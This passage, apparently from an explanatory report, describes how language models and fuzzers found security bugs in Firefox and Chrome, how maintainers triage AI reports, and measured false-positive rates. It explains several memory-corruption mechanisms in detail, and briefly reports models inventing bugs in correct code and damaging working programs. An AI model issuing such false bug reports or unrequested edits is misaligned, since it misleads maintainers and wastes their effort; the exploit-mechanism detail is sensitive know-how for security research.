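| 65,535 | 1111111111111111 | 65,535 |
| 65,536 | 10000000000000000 | 0 |
| 65,537 | 10000000000000001 | 1 |
| 70,000 | 10001000101110000 | 4,464 |

At a true distance of 65,536, Firefox would read back zero, as if the cell started in that row, and layout code that relies on the distance would look for the cell in the wrong place. The seventeenth bit falls on a neighbouring bit that Firefox 149 leaves unused. At 131,072, the eighteenth bit would instead set a flag that marks the position as part of a cell spanning several columns.

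Mozilla's *rowspan values are capped at 8190* records a 2011 complaint about a table with 15,000 linked items, which Firefox drew incorrectly after row 8,190. Firefox then stored the distance in a 13-bit field, which could count only to 8,191. A developer took three bits from the field for column spans, which never needed to exceed 1,000, and raised the `rowspan` limit to 65,534.

That limit applies to the number written in the attribute. With `rowspan="0"`, that number is acceptable, and the distance depends on how many rows the page adds. About five years before the 2011 change, a reviewer asked what would happen to zero rowspans if the number of rows later increased, in a comment on a patch to the same code that Mozilla has preserved. The question concerned a different bug, but it shows that someone had thought about the relevant condition.

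According to Mozilla, fuzzers had missed this bug for years even though its test case was extremely small. They had certainly tested the surrounding code, because Mozilla's *Assertion failure* records that a fuzzer triggered an error about an invalid row number there in 2023. Fuzzers likely missed the bug because they tend to use small pages, which load quickly, and it needs a very large table. Measuring code coverage doesn't steer them toward large tables, because a table with ten rows can run the same lines of code as one with 70,000. The test case could still be short because a script can add rows in a loop.

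### Two recent mistakes

The WebAssembly bug came from an attempt to make code easier to read. If a program uses an object only within one function, Firefox's optimizing compiler can avoid creating the object and keep its fields as separate values. The compiler must first check that the object never escapes the function, for example by being stored in another object that outlives the function.

Inside the compiler, one object can have several names. In this simplified example, `b` is a second name for the box:

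```
a = new Box
repeat:
    b = a
    shelf.item = b      // the box escapes here
```

The compiler's check followed the box from `a` to `b`, but at the last line it tested whether the program was storing `a`, when it should have tested for `b`, the name it was then following. According to Mozilla's *Escape analysis bypass via phi in [@ IsWasmStructEscaped] leaves uninitialized anyref*, the real check made this mistake and missed the escape. The compiler then removed the instruction that filled in a field of the object, although the program still created the object. The field contained whatever had been in that memory before, and the engine treated it as an address.

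An earlier version of the check identified the stored value by its position, using the number 3. A developer replaced the number with a more readable comparison, and later explained in the report that this had created the vulnerability. Mozilla shipped the change in Firefox 137 as part of a larger patch. A reviewer could easily have approved it, because the comparison is correct when the check starts and becomes wrong only after the check moves on to another name.

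Mozilla says its own staff and outside researchers had fuzzed this code extensively. It does not say why they missed the bug. To trigger it, a program has to store one object inside another in a loop, often enough for the optimizing compiler to run. A fuzzer can generate programs like that, but few random programs will have the right arrangement.

The type confusion in messages to the parent process came from a project meant to make Firefox safer. Content processes had been able to send almost any JavaScript value to privileged code in the parent. Mozilla's *[meta] Type checking for JS IPC messages* notes that attackers had used this in two Pwn2Own exploits. Andrew McCreight, a Firefox developer, was adding checks on the types of these values and needed a new way to encode them. McCreight's *New serializer for child-to-parent JS actor messages* (2025) announced that Firefox's development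 version began using the new encoding that December.

The error involved NaN ("not a number"), the value a program gets when it divides zero by zero. A 64-bit floating-point number can represent NaN with any of 2⁵³ − 2 bit patterns. JavaScript needs only one, so SpiderMonkey uses some of the others to represent values that are not numbers, such as objects. In an object's pattern, 17 bits mark the type and the other 47 hold the object's address.

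This is safe as long as the engine converts every incoming NaN to the standard pattern. Mozilla's *NaN-boxing type confusion in JSIPCValue deserialization* reports that the new code copied the bits unchanged. A compromised content process could send a number that the parent would treat as an object at an address the attacker chose. The older encoding had handled such numbers correctly.

This bug reached users in only one main release, Firefox 148, before Mozilla fixed it in the next, so there is little survival to explain. A content process that works properly would not normally send an unusual NaN, and ordinary tests would not have sent one either. The new encoding may also have been fuzzed less. Mozilla had built a dedicated fuzzing test for the older encoding, partly because mistakes in reading these messages can lead to sandbox escapes, but it is unclear whether the new encoding had a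 similar test at the time.

### Input from the wrong side

The remaining three bugs involve data from a source that most browser tests treat as trustworthy. In the DNS bug, that source is a server. Firefox uses the Domain Name System (DNS) to translate a website's name into an address and to learn about the site's encryption settings. DNS replies usually arrive over UDP, a protocol for short messages. If a reply is too long, the browser can ask again over TCP, which handles longer ones. An error in the code for this case made Firefox read past the end of a buffer, exposing some of the parent process's memory.

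The model reproduced the bug by intercepting the system's DNS functions and returning replies that a malicious server could have sent. A fuzzer that varies only web pages cannot control those replies, which may explain why the bug survived. Mozilla's description of the simulated server supports this explanation, but Mozilla does not give it as the reason.

In the RLBox bug, the untrusted values come from a confined library. The library normally returns sensible values, so the gap in Firefox's checks on them makes no difference. To find the bug, someone has to ask what the library could return if an attacker controlled it. Fuzzing the library with damaged files would mostly test the library's own code. This explanation is also an inference, since Mozilla does not explain in its summary why earlier tests missed the gap.

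Mozilla says the wallpaper bug survived because reasoning about trust is hard to automate. The parent process decoded an image from a content process, which caused no memory error by itself. But an attacker could take over the parent if an image decoder had a separate bug, though Mozilla did not claim that such a bug existed.

People also find errors of trust, often by starting from a known one. Mozilla's *Structured Clone IPC Serialization doesn't perform process validations* describes one that a Mozilla engineer reported. Somebody had already noticed that Firefox did not check whether a process was entitled to know about certain browser windows. During the fix for ordinary messages, the engineer realised that another way of sending the same information also lacked the check.

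### Could an expert have found them?

When Mozilla announced the 271 bugs in April, Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, said Mozilla had seen no bug that "an elite human researcher" could not have found, SecurityWeek reported. He also rejected predictions that future models would discover entirely new forms of vulnerability that humans could not understand.

The twelve public reports support the claim about existing bugs. Security researchers already knew about re-entry, race conditions, integer overflows and missing checks. People had found other bugs in XSLT, and a reviewer had asked about zero rowspans long before a model produced the crash. Mozilla's engineers could follow the reasoning in the reports and often fix the code with a small change, such as the one-line fix for the WebAssembly bug. Two engineers called the discovery of the NaN bug "a great find", which is praise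 for skill but does not suggest that they found the bug hard to understand.

The claim is hard to test, however, because "could have found" sets no time limit. Expert researchers had 20 years to find the XSLT bug and did not report it. Mozilla's search method may also make the claim more likely to be true. Its harness mostly accepts failures that existing tools can recognise, and people must understand each report before they fix the bug. If a model proposed a new kind of vulnerability that caused no recognisable failure, Mozilla might discard it as a false positive.

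Even if Holley is right about every individual bug, an elite researcher could not have found all 271 in a few months. If finding and demonstrating each bug took two weeks, the full set would take 542 weeks, or more than ten years of uninterrupted work. Two weeks is only a guess, and some bugs would take much less. But few people have this skill, and each would have to choose between rereading 20-year-old XSLT code and looking somewhere more promising, while a model can search both.

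## How do maintainers tell a real vulnerability from a false alarm?

A language model can write a convincing report of a bug that does not exist. Mozilla says that anyone can easily prompt a model to find a "problem" in some code, but that maintainers need much longer to respond.

In the slideshow example, a model could report its first, mistaken theory about `showSlide` in seconds and still describe the line accurately. To refute the theory, a maintainer has to check every caller of the function. In a real browser, those callers may be spread over dozens of files that other people wrote, and checking them could take hours without improving the program.

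Developers call false vulnerability reports generated by AI "AI slop". In January 2026, the curl project, which maintains a widely used program for transferring data, ended its bug bounty to stop them (*AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment*, 2026). Bounties can make the problem worse, since a reporter may be paid for one correct guess in a hundred and loses almost nothing on the other 99. In a 2026 article, Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which works on a common encryption library, called the AI reports of about 18 months earlier "appalling" (Pogorelec, *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*).

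Models still raise false alarms when nothing checks their work. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, Mahon (2026) had several models repeatedly look for bugs and fix them without testing the results. The models consistently claimed to find bugs in programs that had none, and they damaged correct programs more often than they repaired faulty ones. In many runs, the model ended up adding and removing the same change indefinitely. Mahon also found a pattern in the models' internal activity that controls how readily they edit code, and suggests that correct code can wrongly activate their representation of "buggy code". The error rates from these repair tasks don't carry over to browser audits, but the results make it less likely that better models alone explain the improvement in browser reports.

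### What a useful report contains

Mozilla's engineers told Ben Asher and colleagues that they trusted Claude's reports because each came with a minimal test case, a detailed proof of concept and a candidate patch.

An engineer can check the claim by running a test case. The test case should be minimal so that the engineer doesn't have to work out which lines of a 2,000-line page matter to the crash. In a five-line page, the cause is almost obvious. The proof of concept shows what goes wrong and what an attacker might gain. The patch shows where the reporter thinks the mistake is. For the slideshow bug, the patch might change the pointer on line 2 of `nextSlide` to a strong pointer, and a developer could understand the diagnosis from that change even if they preferred a different fix.

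A candidate patch can also mislead maintainers. Deleting line 3 of `nextSlide` would stop the crash, but pages would no longer receive the event. Ben Asher and colleagues therefore check that the original test case no longer triggers the bug and that the program's existing tests still pass. They treat these checks as the minimum for a plausible patch and advise maintainers to review the patch as closely as any other outside contribution. A patch could pass both checks and still leave another way to trigger the same bug.

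When maintainers require a test case, the reporter does most of the work of ruling out wrong theories, because the reporter's computer has to try to make the browser fail. Mozilla could accept Anthropic's unreviewed crashes in bulk because its engineers could rerun them all. Arapov, of OpenSSL, said Anthropic's reports, including raw model output, were as good as those from people and sometimes better, and that engineers can verify a report immediately if it includes a working exploit.

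### Triage of one report

Triage means deciding whether a report is valid and how urgent it is. Suppose Mozilla receives the slideshow report. An engineer or an automated system first opens the test page in a sanitizer build of the current Firefox with its normal settings. AddressSanitizer should report the same use-after-free. If it doesn't, the report may still be correct, because somebody may have fixed the bug since the reporter's version, or the bug may be a race condition that appears only once in many runs.

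Maintainers next check whether Mozilla already knows about the bug. Automated systems compare crash signatures, which are short labels made from the list of functions running when the program failed. If a page's script and a keyboard shortcut can both call `nextSlide`, the same bug can produce two signatures.

Groß describes a probable duplicate report in V8. On 11 May 2026, Chrome's automated system filed a crash that a fuzzer had found and assigned it to an engineer. The system closed the report later that day because the test case had stopped failing. Most likely, a developer had fixed the same bug under another report with a slightly different signature. No developer had touched the closed report, but a simple count would include it as a separate bug.

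Developers must also check whether an attacker can reach the faulty code. In the slideshow example, an attacker can, because the test page uses only functions that any website can call. If the page had called a function that exists only in fuzzing builds, a developer would need to find a way to reach the same state from an ordinary website. Developers sometimes close a report because the behaviour is intentional.

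These steps can shrink a total considerably. From April to September 2026, Google's Big Sleep agent filed 441 reports about V8, and 95 of them were classed as vulnerabilities. Groß then removed duplicates, intended behaviour and reports not mentioned in any fix, which left 45. The other 396 were not all false alarms, because in its early months the agent found many real configuration problems that had little effect on security, such as a faulty mechanism for blocking unsafe settings. Groß's filter may also have removed real bugs that a developer fixed under another report's number.

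### Severity without an exploit

The last step is to rate the bug's severity. On Mozilla's scale, the slideshow bug would rate high, because a user can trigger it just by opening a page.

Mozilla treats most use-after-frees that AddressSanitizer reports as real vulnerabilities without building an exploit, because it assumes that someone could exploit any such bug with enough effort. It says that engineers who try to judge exploitability may wrongly dismiss a dangerous bug, and that they could use the time to find and fix others.

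Working out whether an attacker could exploit a bug gains little if Mozilla would fix the bug anyway, and it can take much longer than the fix. As a made-up example, suppose the analysis takes an expert a week and the fix takes a developer a day. For 180 bugs, the analysis would take 180 weeks and the fixes 36 working weeks. Even if the expert found no way to exploit a bug, an attacker with more time or a better idea might.

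People do sometimes underrate bugs, as with the 30 known Firefox issues that GPT-6 Cyber showed to be more severe.

The objection to the rule is that it overstates danger, because it can give the same rating to a use-after-free that lets an attacker take control of a content process and to one where the attacker can never influence the freed memory. Mozilla accepts that a high-severity bug is not necessarily a practical exploit. An attacker also has to get past the sandbox and defences such as address space layout randomisation, in which the operating system places a program's memory at unpredictable addresses. The count of 180 high-severity bugs in Firefox 150 therefore doesn't show how many could be used to take over a computer.

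Overstated ratings also make it harder to decide what to fix first, because if two-thirds of the bugs are rated high, the rating does not help rank them against each other. Mozilla can tolerate this because it has a large team and normally fixes moderate and low bugs too. A project with two volunteers might need finer ratings. Mozilla's rule is a sensible way to choose what to fix, but the number of high-severity bugs is a poor measure of how many attacks were possible.

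### Three CVEs and 271 bugs

These questions of counting and severity caused a dispute over Firefox 150. When Mozilla announced the 271 bugs in April, it had not published what kinds of bugs they were. Outsiders had only the security advisory, which credited three CVEs to Claude. SecurityWeek inferred that many of the 271 were probably less severe or did not qualify for a public CVE. Some of the fixes might have been extra precautions, or might have addressed bugs in code that no attacker could exploit.

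Mozilla replied in May that the 271 bugs were among the 316 grouped under three shared CVEs, along with bugs found by fuzzing, manual inspection and other models. The three CVEs credited to Claude were for different bugs, which Anthropic's researchers had sent to Mozilla a couple of months earlier. Readers of the advisory might have mistaken these bugs for a small, serious subset of the 271.

Mozilla also published its severity ratings. It rated about two-thirds of the 271 bugs high severity and 91 lower, so most were not minor by its ratings, though SecurityWeek's "many" was a fair description of the 91. SecurityWeek was also right that the advisory alone did not support the headline figure, but the number of CVEs was not evidence that many of the bugs were less severe.

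Mozilla's answer leaves more doubt about how dangerous the bugs are than about the CVEs. Its staff rated the bugs' severity without testing whether exploits would work, so some of the 180 high-severity bugs may be impossible to exploit in practice, as SecurityWeek suggested.

### How often the models are wrong

Mozilla's account gives no false-positive rate for its pipeline. The best measurements come from Anthropic's search of other open-source software, where outside security firms review some of the findings. The firms reproduce each bug, decide whether it is real, rate it, and write a report for the project's maintainers.

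Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives results up to 22 May 2026, and Anthropic's public dashboard gives results up to 2 November. The table also includes a separate test that Pogorelec reported, in which penetration testers (people who attack systems with the owner's permission) assessed high- and critical-severity findings from 48 projects.

| Review | Findings reviewed | Judged real | False positives |
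| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside firms, to May 2026 | 1,900 | 1,726 | 9.2% |
| Outside firms, to November 2026 | 6,376 | 6,009 | 5.8% |
| Penetration testers, early version of a new scanner | 97 | 96 | 1.0% |

The November total includes May's reviews, so the improvement was larger than the table shows. If the two totals use the same method, the firms reviewed 4,476 more findings between those dates and judged 4,283 of them real, a false-positive rate of 4.3% for the newer reviews. The 1% in the last row is less certain because it is based on one invalid finding out of 97, and the true rate for that scanner could be around 5%.

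Anthropic's *About this dashboard* explains that findings counted as real include duplicates and bugs that maintainers will not fix, for example because they fall outside the attacks the project tries to resist. In the penetration testers' sample, 11 of the 96 real findings were duplicates, leaving 85 that met Anthropic's criteria for reporting, or 88% of the original 97. Anthropic lowered several totals on its dashboard in November after discovering that many findings it had already reported were duplicates of one another. It warns that the outside firms can make mistakes too, and considers the number of patches a more reliable sign of impact, though a slow one.

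Claude overrated the severity of real bugs more often than it reported false ones. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reports that reviewers judged 90.6% of one set of findings to be real but confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical. The article also gives a projection of nearly 3,900 high or critical vulnerabilities, which at that rate implies about 6,250 candidates, presumably the ones Claude had rated high or critical. If so, 9.4% of the findings it rated that highly were false, and another 28.2% were real but less serious.

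Anthropic now records Claude's rating, the outside firm's and the maintainer's separately. Under its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, Anthropic generally accepts the maintainer's rating when the ratings differ. That makes sense for reachability, since a maintainer is more likely to know whether real programs ever use the faulty code the way the test case does.

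### The review backlog

The firms have reviewed only a small part of what the models produced. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported over 29,000 candidates, of which people had reviewed about 6,000. By 2 November, the dashboard showed 37,966 candidates, an increase of between 8,000 and 9,000, and 6,376 reviews, an increase of a few hundred.

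From 22 May to 2 November, the firms averaged about 27 reviews a day. At that rate, reviewing the remaining 31,590 candidates would take more than three years, even if the models found no new ones.

The 94.2% success rate may not hold for the backlog, so the backlog does not necessarily contain almost 30,000 real vulnerabilities. Anthropic gives priority to findings that look critical or high in severity, so the reviewed ones are not a random sample. It also counts every distinct crash or hypothesis that Claude produced before triage as a candidate, and some of those may be only a theory about a line of code.

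Many reports reach maintainers without an outside review. Of the 5,087 findings Anthropic had reported by November, it sent 3,225 (63%) directly to the projects, in some cases because maintainers had asked for unreviewed findings. According to Anthropic's disclosure policy, a human researcher has generally confirmed each finding it reports. This is consistent with the 63% figure if Anthropic's own staff checked many of the 3,225 findings, but according to the dashboard, that group may contain false positives.

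In October, Anthropic began offering unreviewed model reports as a regular service. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes free scans for open-source projects that opt in. The service is meant for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious bugs. It probably benefits well-staffed projects, because a false-positive rate of a few percent does less harm than waiting months for a review. Overworked projects may get more correct reports than they can handle, and duplicates and exaggerated severity ratings add to their work.

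### Bugs that leave no crash

Logic bugs are harder to confirm, because no sanitizer checks the implicit rules they break, which Anthropic calls invariants.

A browser should delete a private window's cookies when the user closes the window. Suppose a function skips the deletion if a download is still running. The program uses memory correctly and the window closes as usual, so a fuzzer would not flag the leftover cookies. A tester who noticed them would still have to ask whether the developers had kept them on purpose, perhaps so that the download could stay logged in.

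An oracle is a method for telling correct program behaviour from incorrect behaviour. AddressSanitizer is an oracle for memory errors. In a December 2026 study, Marius Fleischer and three colleagues at Anthropic compared four ways to find logic bugs without a general-purpose oracle and found that the simplest worked best. The study covers both historical bugs and the search for unknown ones. Historical bugs are useful for comparing methods because researchers already know the right answer. With an unknown bug, someone has to establish both that the behaviour happens and that it is wrong.

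Mozilla also did well with simple prompts, but its agents used AddressSanitizer to reject wrong theories. Without that check, a simple method may find more bugs but make them harder for maintainers to confirm.

Tools that rely on crashes miss most silent errors. *LLM-Based Invariant Testing for Software Functional Bugs* (2026) tested several tools on 25 historical bugs from five software libraries. OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects, found two. The paper's own tool, LISA, uses a language model to write test programs and inserts invariants into them as assertions, so that a silent error makes the test fail. LISA found nine more bugs than the best competing tool.

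LISA takes its invariants from a library's documentation and from Daikon, a program that infers rules from the values it records while other programs run. Some of these rules may hold only in the runs Daikon recorded. If every private window in the tests had fewer than 50 cookies, Daikon might propose that limit as an invariant, and the fiftieth cookie would then cause a false alarm. LISA found five bugs using only Daikon's rules, along with many false alarms. It found four using only documentation, because documentation covers basic requirements and omits much else. LISA did better with both sources than with either one alone.

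Another approach is to use a language model as the oracle. *LogicHunter* (2026) did this for three frameworks for building AI agents and found 40 new bugs, 32 of which caused no visible failure. The test generators it was compared with found none, but the comparison is weak because they are designed to catch accidental changes to existing behaviour, not to discover bugs. The model can also be wrong about what a program is supposed to do.

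Browser developers can also build an oracle that checks a single rule. *How To Fuzz for Logic Bugs?* (Drescher, 2026) uses site isolation as a case study. A site-isolation oracle would not have exposed Firefox's wallpaper bug, which broke a different rule. Because crashes are much easier to confirm than logic bugs, logic bugs probably make up a smaller share of totals such as Mozilla's 271 than of all the bugs in the browser.

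## What did the models find in Chrome, and how do they compare with fuzzers?

Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 releases combined. It used language models heavily in this work, but did not say in its announcement how many of the bugs the models found. Groß made a more careful count for V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, comparing two Google tools, the AI agent Big Sleep and the JavaScript fuzzer Fuzzilli, over six months of 2026. Big Sleep found 45 vulnerabilities and Fuzzilli found 37, and each found many that the other did not report.

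### A sandbox escape that survived for 13 years

In early 2026, Google's Gemini harness found a flaw that let a compromised renderer trick the browser process into reading local files. The flaw had been in Chrome for more than 13 years. Google says the discovery convinced many of its engineers that AI could find serious vulnerabilities.

SecurityWeek's *Google AI Uncovers 13-Year-Old Chrome Flaw Amid Record Patching Pace* identifies the bug as CVE-2026-3545, which has a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, and reports that Google fixed it in Chrome 145. The bug arose because the navigation code, which takes the browser from one page to another, did not properly validate some of the data it received.

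The bug was not a memory-safety bug that a sanitizer would flag, which probably helped it go undetected. A fuzzer could have sent the harmful request many times without detecting a failure.

### How much of Chrome's total did AI find?

The 1,072 fixes average 536 per release. The 23 earlier releases, Chrome 126 to 148, had fewer than 1,072 fixes in total, an average of under 47 per release, so the average rose more than elevenfold. SecurityWeek dates the start of the surge to April 2026. By late July, Google had fixed over 1,800 Chrome bugs in 2026, and the latest release had 370 security fixes.

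Google writes that language models now draft candidate fixes for most vulnerabilities, and that this has dramatically increased the rate of fixing. That includes bugs that a fuzzer or an outside researcher found and a model only helped to fix. SecurityWeek goes further than Google by presenting the 1,072 fixes as the result of the Gemini harness.

By March, Google had also received more outside bug reports than in all of 2025, and it changed its reward program to favour bugs that its own tools were not already finding. Some outside researchers were probably using language models too. Mozilla published a breakdown of its April fixes by source, but Google has not done so for Chrome. AI probably had some part in most of the 1,072 fixes, but it may have discovered a much smaller share of the bugs.

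### How Fuzzilli writes JavaScript

Groß's comparison can show whether a model finds more bugs than a good fuzzer, because both tools tested the same changes to V8. The Chrome totals mix old and new bugs from every source, so they can't be used for this. Fuzzilli is also a strong baseline, since Groß developed it specifically for JavaScript engines and had by then led V8's security team. In 2024, Project Zero still thought that a fuzzer built for a particular target would probably be at least as effective as its AI agent at finding vulnerabilities.

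A fuzzer for JavaScript engines has to write programs that are both valid and unusual. Doyensec's *Fuzzing JavaScript Engines with Fuzzilli* (2020) describes an attempt with Dharma, a simpler tool that builds programs from grammar rules. The rules needed to generate valid code that did something interesting were too complicated, and most of the output had syntax errors. An engine's parser rejects such programs before they reach the compiler, so they cannot reveal compiler bugs.

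Fuzzilli avoids this problem by not editing JavaScript directly. As Aitel (2023), in *Fussing about with fuzzers*, explains, it alters programs in an intermediate language of its own and then translates them into JavaScript. The following program is a simplified illustration:

```
Intermediate language            JavaScript
v0 = the integer 10
v1 = an array of length v0       a = new Array(10)
v2 = the integer 3
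v3 = element v2 of v1            b = a[3]
```

A random change to the JavaScript text, such as deleting a bracket, would usually make the program invalid. Fuzzilli can instead make the last instruction use `v0` in place of `v2`. The JavaScript line becomes `b = a[10]`, where index 10 is just past the end of a ten-element array. The program is still valid, and a correct engine returns `undefined`. If the engine's compiler had wrongly removed the length check, the program would read memory outside the array.

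Fuzzilli can also insert new instructions or combine parts of two programs. It uses code coverage to select which programs to keep for further changes. *A Short Survey on JavaScript Fuzzers* (2020) calls it possibly the first publicly available JavaScript fuzzer to use coverage this way, and dates its release to March 2019. The survey lists V8, SpiderMonkey and Safari's JavaScriptCore as the engines Fuzzilli could test.

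Fuzzilli mainly targets optimizing compilers (Groß, Koch and colleagues, *FUZZILLI*, 2023). A useful test program therefore has to call the same function often enough for the engine to compile it, and then break an assumption in the compiled code, for example by passing the function a string after thousands of integers.

Fuzzilli also writes programs from scratch. JavaScript code can examine its own values while it runs, for example by listing an object's functions. In a 2023 conference talk, Groß and Smith described using this ability to generate better test programs. A generator can call a function from that list instead of guessing, which would mostly produce errors.

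### How Big Sleep reviews changes

Once a day, Google prompts Big Sleep to review new code changes to V8 and write a proof-of-concept test case for any bug it finds. Fuzzilli runs continuously on many machines, some of which usually pick up a new change within a few hours.

Suppose a commit lets the compiler skip a length check on arrays that the program has already checked once. Big Sleep can read the commit, look for operations that might shorten an array after the check, and write a script that uses one. Fuzzilli generates programs without reading the commit. One of them may happen to shorten an array at the right moment, which is more likely than it sounds because Fuzzilli runs so many programs.

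Both tools send their crashes to ClusterFuzz, Google's system for running fuzzers and processing their results. It does basic triage and files reports in Chrome's issue tracker. Since the two tools also test the same code, the tracker is a reasonable place to compare them.

### Why the ranking reverses twice

Groß counted the reports filed from April, when the automatic Big Sleep pipeline started, to the end of September. With each stricter definition of a finding, a different tool had the most findings.

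| What counts as a finding | Fuzzilli | Big Sleep |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any report | 316 | 441 |
| A report classed as a vulnerability | 178 | 95 |
| A vulnerability with at least one fix, excluding duplicates and intended behaviour | 37 | 45 |

Big Sleep has the most reports overall, partly because it reported many configuration problems in its early months. Counting only vulnerabilities removes 346 of Big Sleep's reports and 138 of Fuzzilli's, which puts Fuzzilli well ahead.

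Counting only vulnerabilities that were fixed then removes 141 of Fuzzilli's 178 (79%) but 50 of Big Sleep's 95 (53%). Groß does not break down these losses by cause. Duplicates are a likely explanation, because many copies of Fuzzilli run at once and can trigger the same bug with different crash signatures.

The last row is the best of the three for comparing how many security problems each tool exposed, because it counts only reports that led a developer to change the code. However, a tool loses credit if a developer fixes its bug under another report's number. Only 12% of Fuzzilli's reports and 10% of Big Sleep's remained after all stages, so neither tool's raw total was a good measure of its useful findings.

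Groß calls 45 against 37 roughly a tie, with a small advantage for Big Sleep. A simple calculation supports this. If each of the 82 vulnerabilities had been equally likely to come from either tool, independently of the others, the typical size of a chance difference between the totals would be

√82 ≈ 9.

The actual difference was 8. Another six months could easily put Fuzzilli ahead, even if neither tool changed.

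A tie on V8 is still a strong result for Big Sleep, because V8 is where a fuzzer should do best. An agent might compare more favorably with fuzzers in parts of Chrome that they cover less well, but Groß tested only one engine, one fuzzer and one agent, and leaves other combinations to future work. The comparison also covers only newly added code, so it doesn't show which method would be better at finding a bug as old as the one in Chrome's navigation code.

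The comparison also doesn't show which method is cheaper. Google has done some work to make ClusterFuzz more efficient but not Big Sleep, and it has tuned neither tool to find bugs at the lowest cost. If Big Sleep needed ten times as much computing to find its 45 vulnerabilities as Fuzzilli needed to find its 37, a company with a fixed budget might still prefer the fuzzer.

### How many bugs can both tools find?

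If both tools kept finding the same bugs, Google could switch one off and lose little. Groß therefore estimated the overlap in two ways, which gave very different results.

The lower estimate of the overlap, 25%, comes from the issue tracker and refers to specific bugs that both tools reported over the six months. If the percentage applies to the vulnerabilities with fixes, 45 from Big Sleep and 37 from Fuzzilli, the tools had between 9 and 16 in common, depending on whether it is a share of one tool's total or of all the distinct bugs. Even with 16 in common, Big Sleep found 29 vulnerabilities that Fuzzilli didn't, and Fuzzilli found 21 that Big Sleep didn't.

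Groß warns that this method tends to underestimate overlap. One probable reason is that the tracker records which tool reported a bug, and the bug may be fixed before another tool can find it. For example, if Fuzzilli finds a bug three hours after a commit and a developer fixes it that afternoon, Big Sleep may never report it. Two reports of the same bug can also have different crash signatures, which makes the match harder to spot.

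The higher estimate, roughly 60%, comes from dedicated experiments on vulnerabilities reported since 2023. These experiments tested theoretical overlap, the extent to which the two methods can find the same bugs, regardless of which method led to the original report.

Both estimates could be right. For example, suppose there are 20 bugs, of which both tools can find 12, only Fuzzilli can find 4, and only Big Sleep can find the other 4.

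| | Bugs | Overlap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both tools are able to find | 12 of 20 | 60% |
| Developers fix before the slower tool reports them | 7 | |
| Both tools actually report | 5 of 20 | 25% |

The experiments may also be biased. Past vulnerabilities include only bugs that somebody has found, and some methods find certain kinds more easily than others. A language model may also reproduce a public bug because it was in the training data, as Anthropic's researchers suspected when Claude reproduced old Firefox CVEs. This could make the overlap look larger than it would be for new bugs.

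Groß recommends that software makers use both methods, and that conclusion holds at either figure. With a 60% overlap, about two in five of the vulnerabilities could still be found by only one method.

### What only one method finds

Google writes that fuzzing remains especially effective at finding bugs that involve distant parts of the code or "a combination of seemingly unrelated operations". A model can read the whole source tree, but it usually tests a combination because there is some reason to think it will fail. A fuzzer can combine operations without any such reason. For example, it can put a regular expression inside a loop that also resizes an array and calls a WebAssembly function, which sometimes causes a crash that nobody would have predicted.

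At Mozilla, models found a bug in Firefox's `<legend>` element that depends on widely separated code, so they can find some bugs of this type. Google does not give a count, so its statement is better evidence that fuzzers still find such bugs than that models are bad at finding them.

Fuzzers have more trouble with concurrency bugs, such as race conditions. In 2023, Groß and Smith listed them among the bugs that were still hard to find by fuzzing. A fuzzer may generate the right program but discard it because the threads ran in a harmless order. A model can detect from the source code that two threads share data without a lock, then write a test that makes the order that triggers the bug more likely, as one did with the 10,000 fingerprints in Firefox's WebTransport bug.

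Fuzzers can also miss a bug that needs an unusually large input. Park and Yun (2026), in *Agentic Fuzzing*, describe an example in V8. One of its compilers, Turboshaft, represents a program as a graph of operations and stores each operation's number of inputs in 16 bits, so the limit is again 65,535. A WebAssembly program can contain tables of possible jumps, with one input for each entry. V8 limits a single table to 65,520 entries, which fits. But two tables of 33,000 entries can lead to the same place, where the compiler has to store

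33,000 + 33,000 = 66,000 inputs.

It keeps only the lowest 16 bits, so 66,000 becomes 464 (66,000 − 65,536). Later stages of the compiler then use the wrong number and can access memory out of bounds. The only guard against this was a debug assertion. As with the HTML table in Firefox, coverage does little to guide a fuzzer toward such large numbers.

### Using old bugs as starting points

Park and Yun found the Turboshaft bug with AFuzz, a system they built at KAIST, a South Korean university. An ordinary fuzzer can start from an old bug's test case and alter it, whereas AFuzz gives the old bug to an agent, which works out what caused it and looks for the same mistake elsewhere.

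The agent started from a bug in Maglev, another of V8's compilers, that also involved storing a count of inputs in 16 bits. The test case for that bug was a JavaScript function with a very large number of local variables. A short series of changes would not turn that function into a WebAssembly program with two jump tables. A search for similar code would probably have failed too, because the two compilers store the count in different ways. The agent could connect the two bugs because both pieces of code rest on the same wrong assumption, that the count will always fit.

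AFuzz divides the work among four agents. One analyses the old bug, and another searches V8 for places where the same thing might go wrong. A third writes and runs test programs for each suspected bug. The fourth repeats any successful test and rejects it if, for example, it depends on switching off a security check. AFuzz also records which suspected bugs it has already investigated at each place in the code, because many old bugs have similar causes and would otherwise lead the agents back to the same spot.

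Park and Yun collected 3,146 old V8 security bugs but could afford to use only about 750. AFuzz, using Claude Opus 4.6, ran for roughly a month between February and April 2026 and found 40 bugs, including three duplicates. Google paid $35,000 for four of them, and two received CVEs. Many of the others made V8 produce incorrect results or depart from the JavaScript standard, some only on rare types of processor, and six required experimental features that V8 had not yet switched on. The total of 40 is therefore not comparable with Big Sleep's 45 vulnerabilities.

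To check whether fuzzing would have missed these bugs, Park and Yun ran Fuzzilli for 72 hours. It found nothing and reached 17.85% of the code. This is weak evidence against fuzzing, because Google had been running Fuzzilli on V8 for years and had already removed most of the bugs a three-day run could find. Google's own runs later found 37 vulnerabilities in new code from April to September. The 72-hour run supports the narrower claim that the bugs AFuzz found were hard for this fuzzer to reach.

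One of the bugs AFuzz reported was a duplicate that V8's fuzzers had found a day earlier. A V8 developer still thanked the researchers because "our fuzzers didn't provide an explanation of what's happening". Such a report may save a developer hours of work, but it doesn't add to the agent's count of discoveries.

### Cost and luck

Park and Yun also measured costs, which Groß could not usefully compare. They ran AFuzz on 100 old bugs and compared it with a single agent that had the same instructions but did all the work itself.

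| | Four agents | One agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New bugs found | 9 | 8 |
| False positives | 1 | 1 |
| Total cost | $2,846 | $1,189 |
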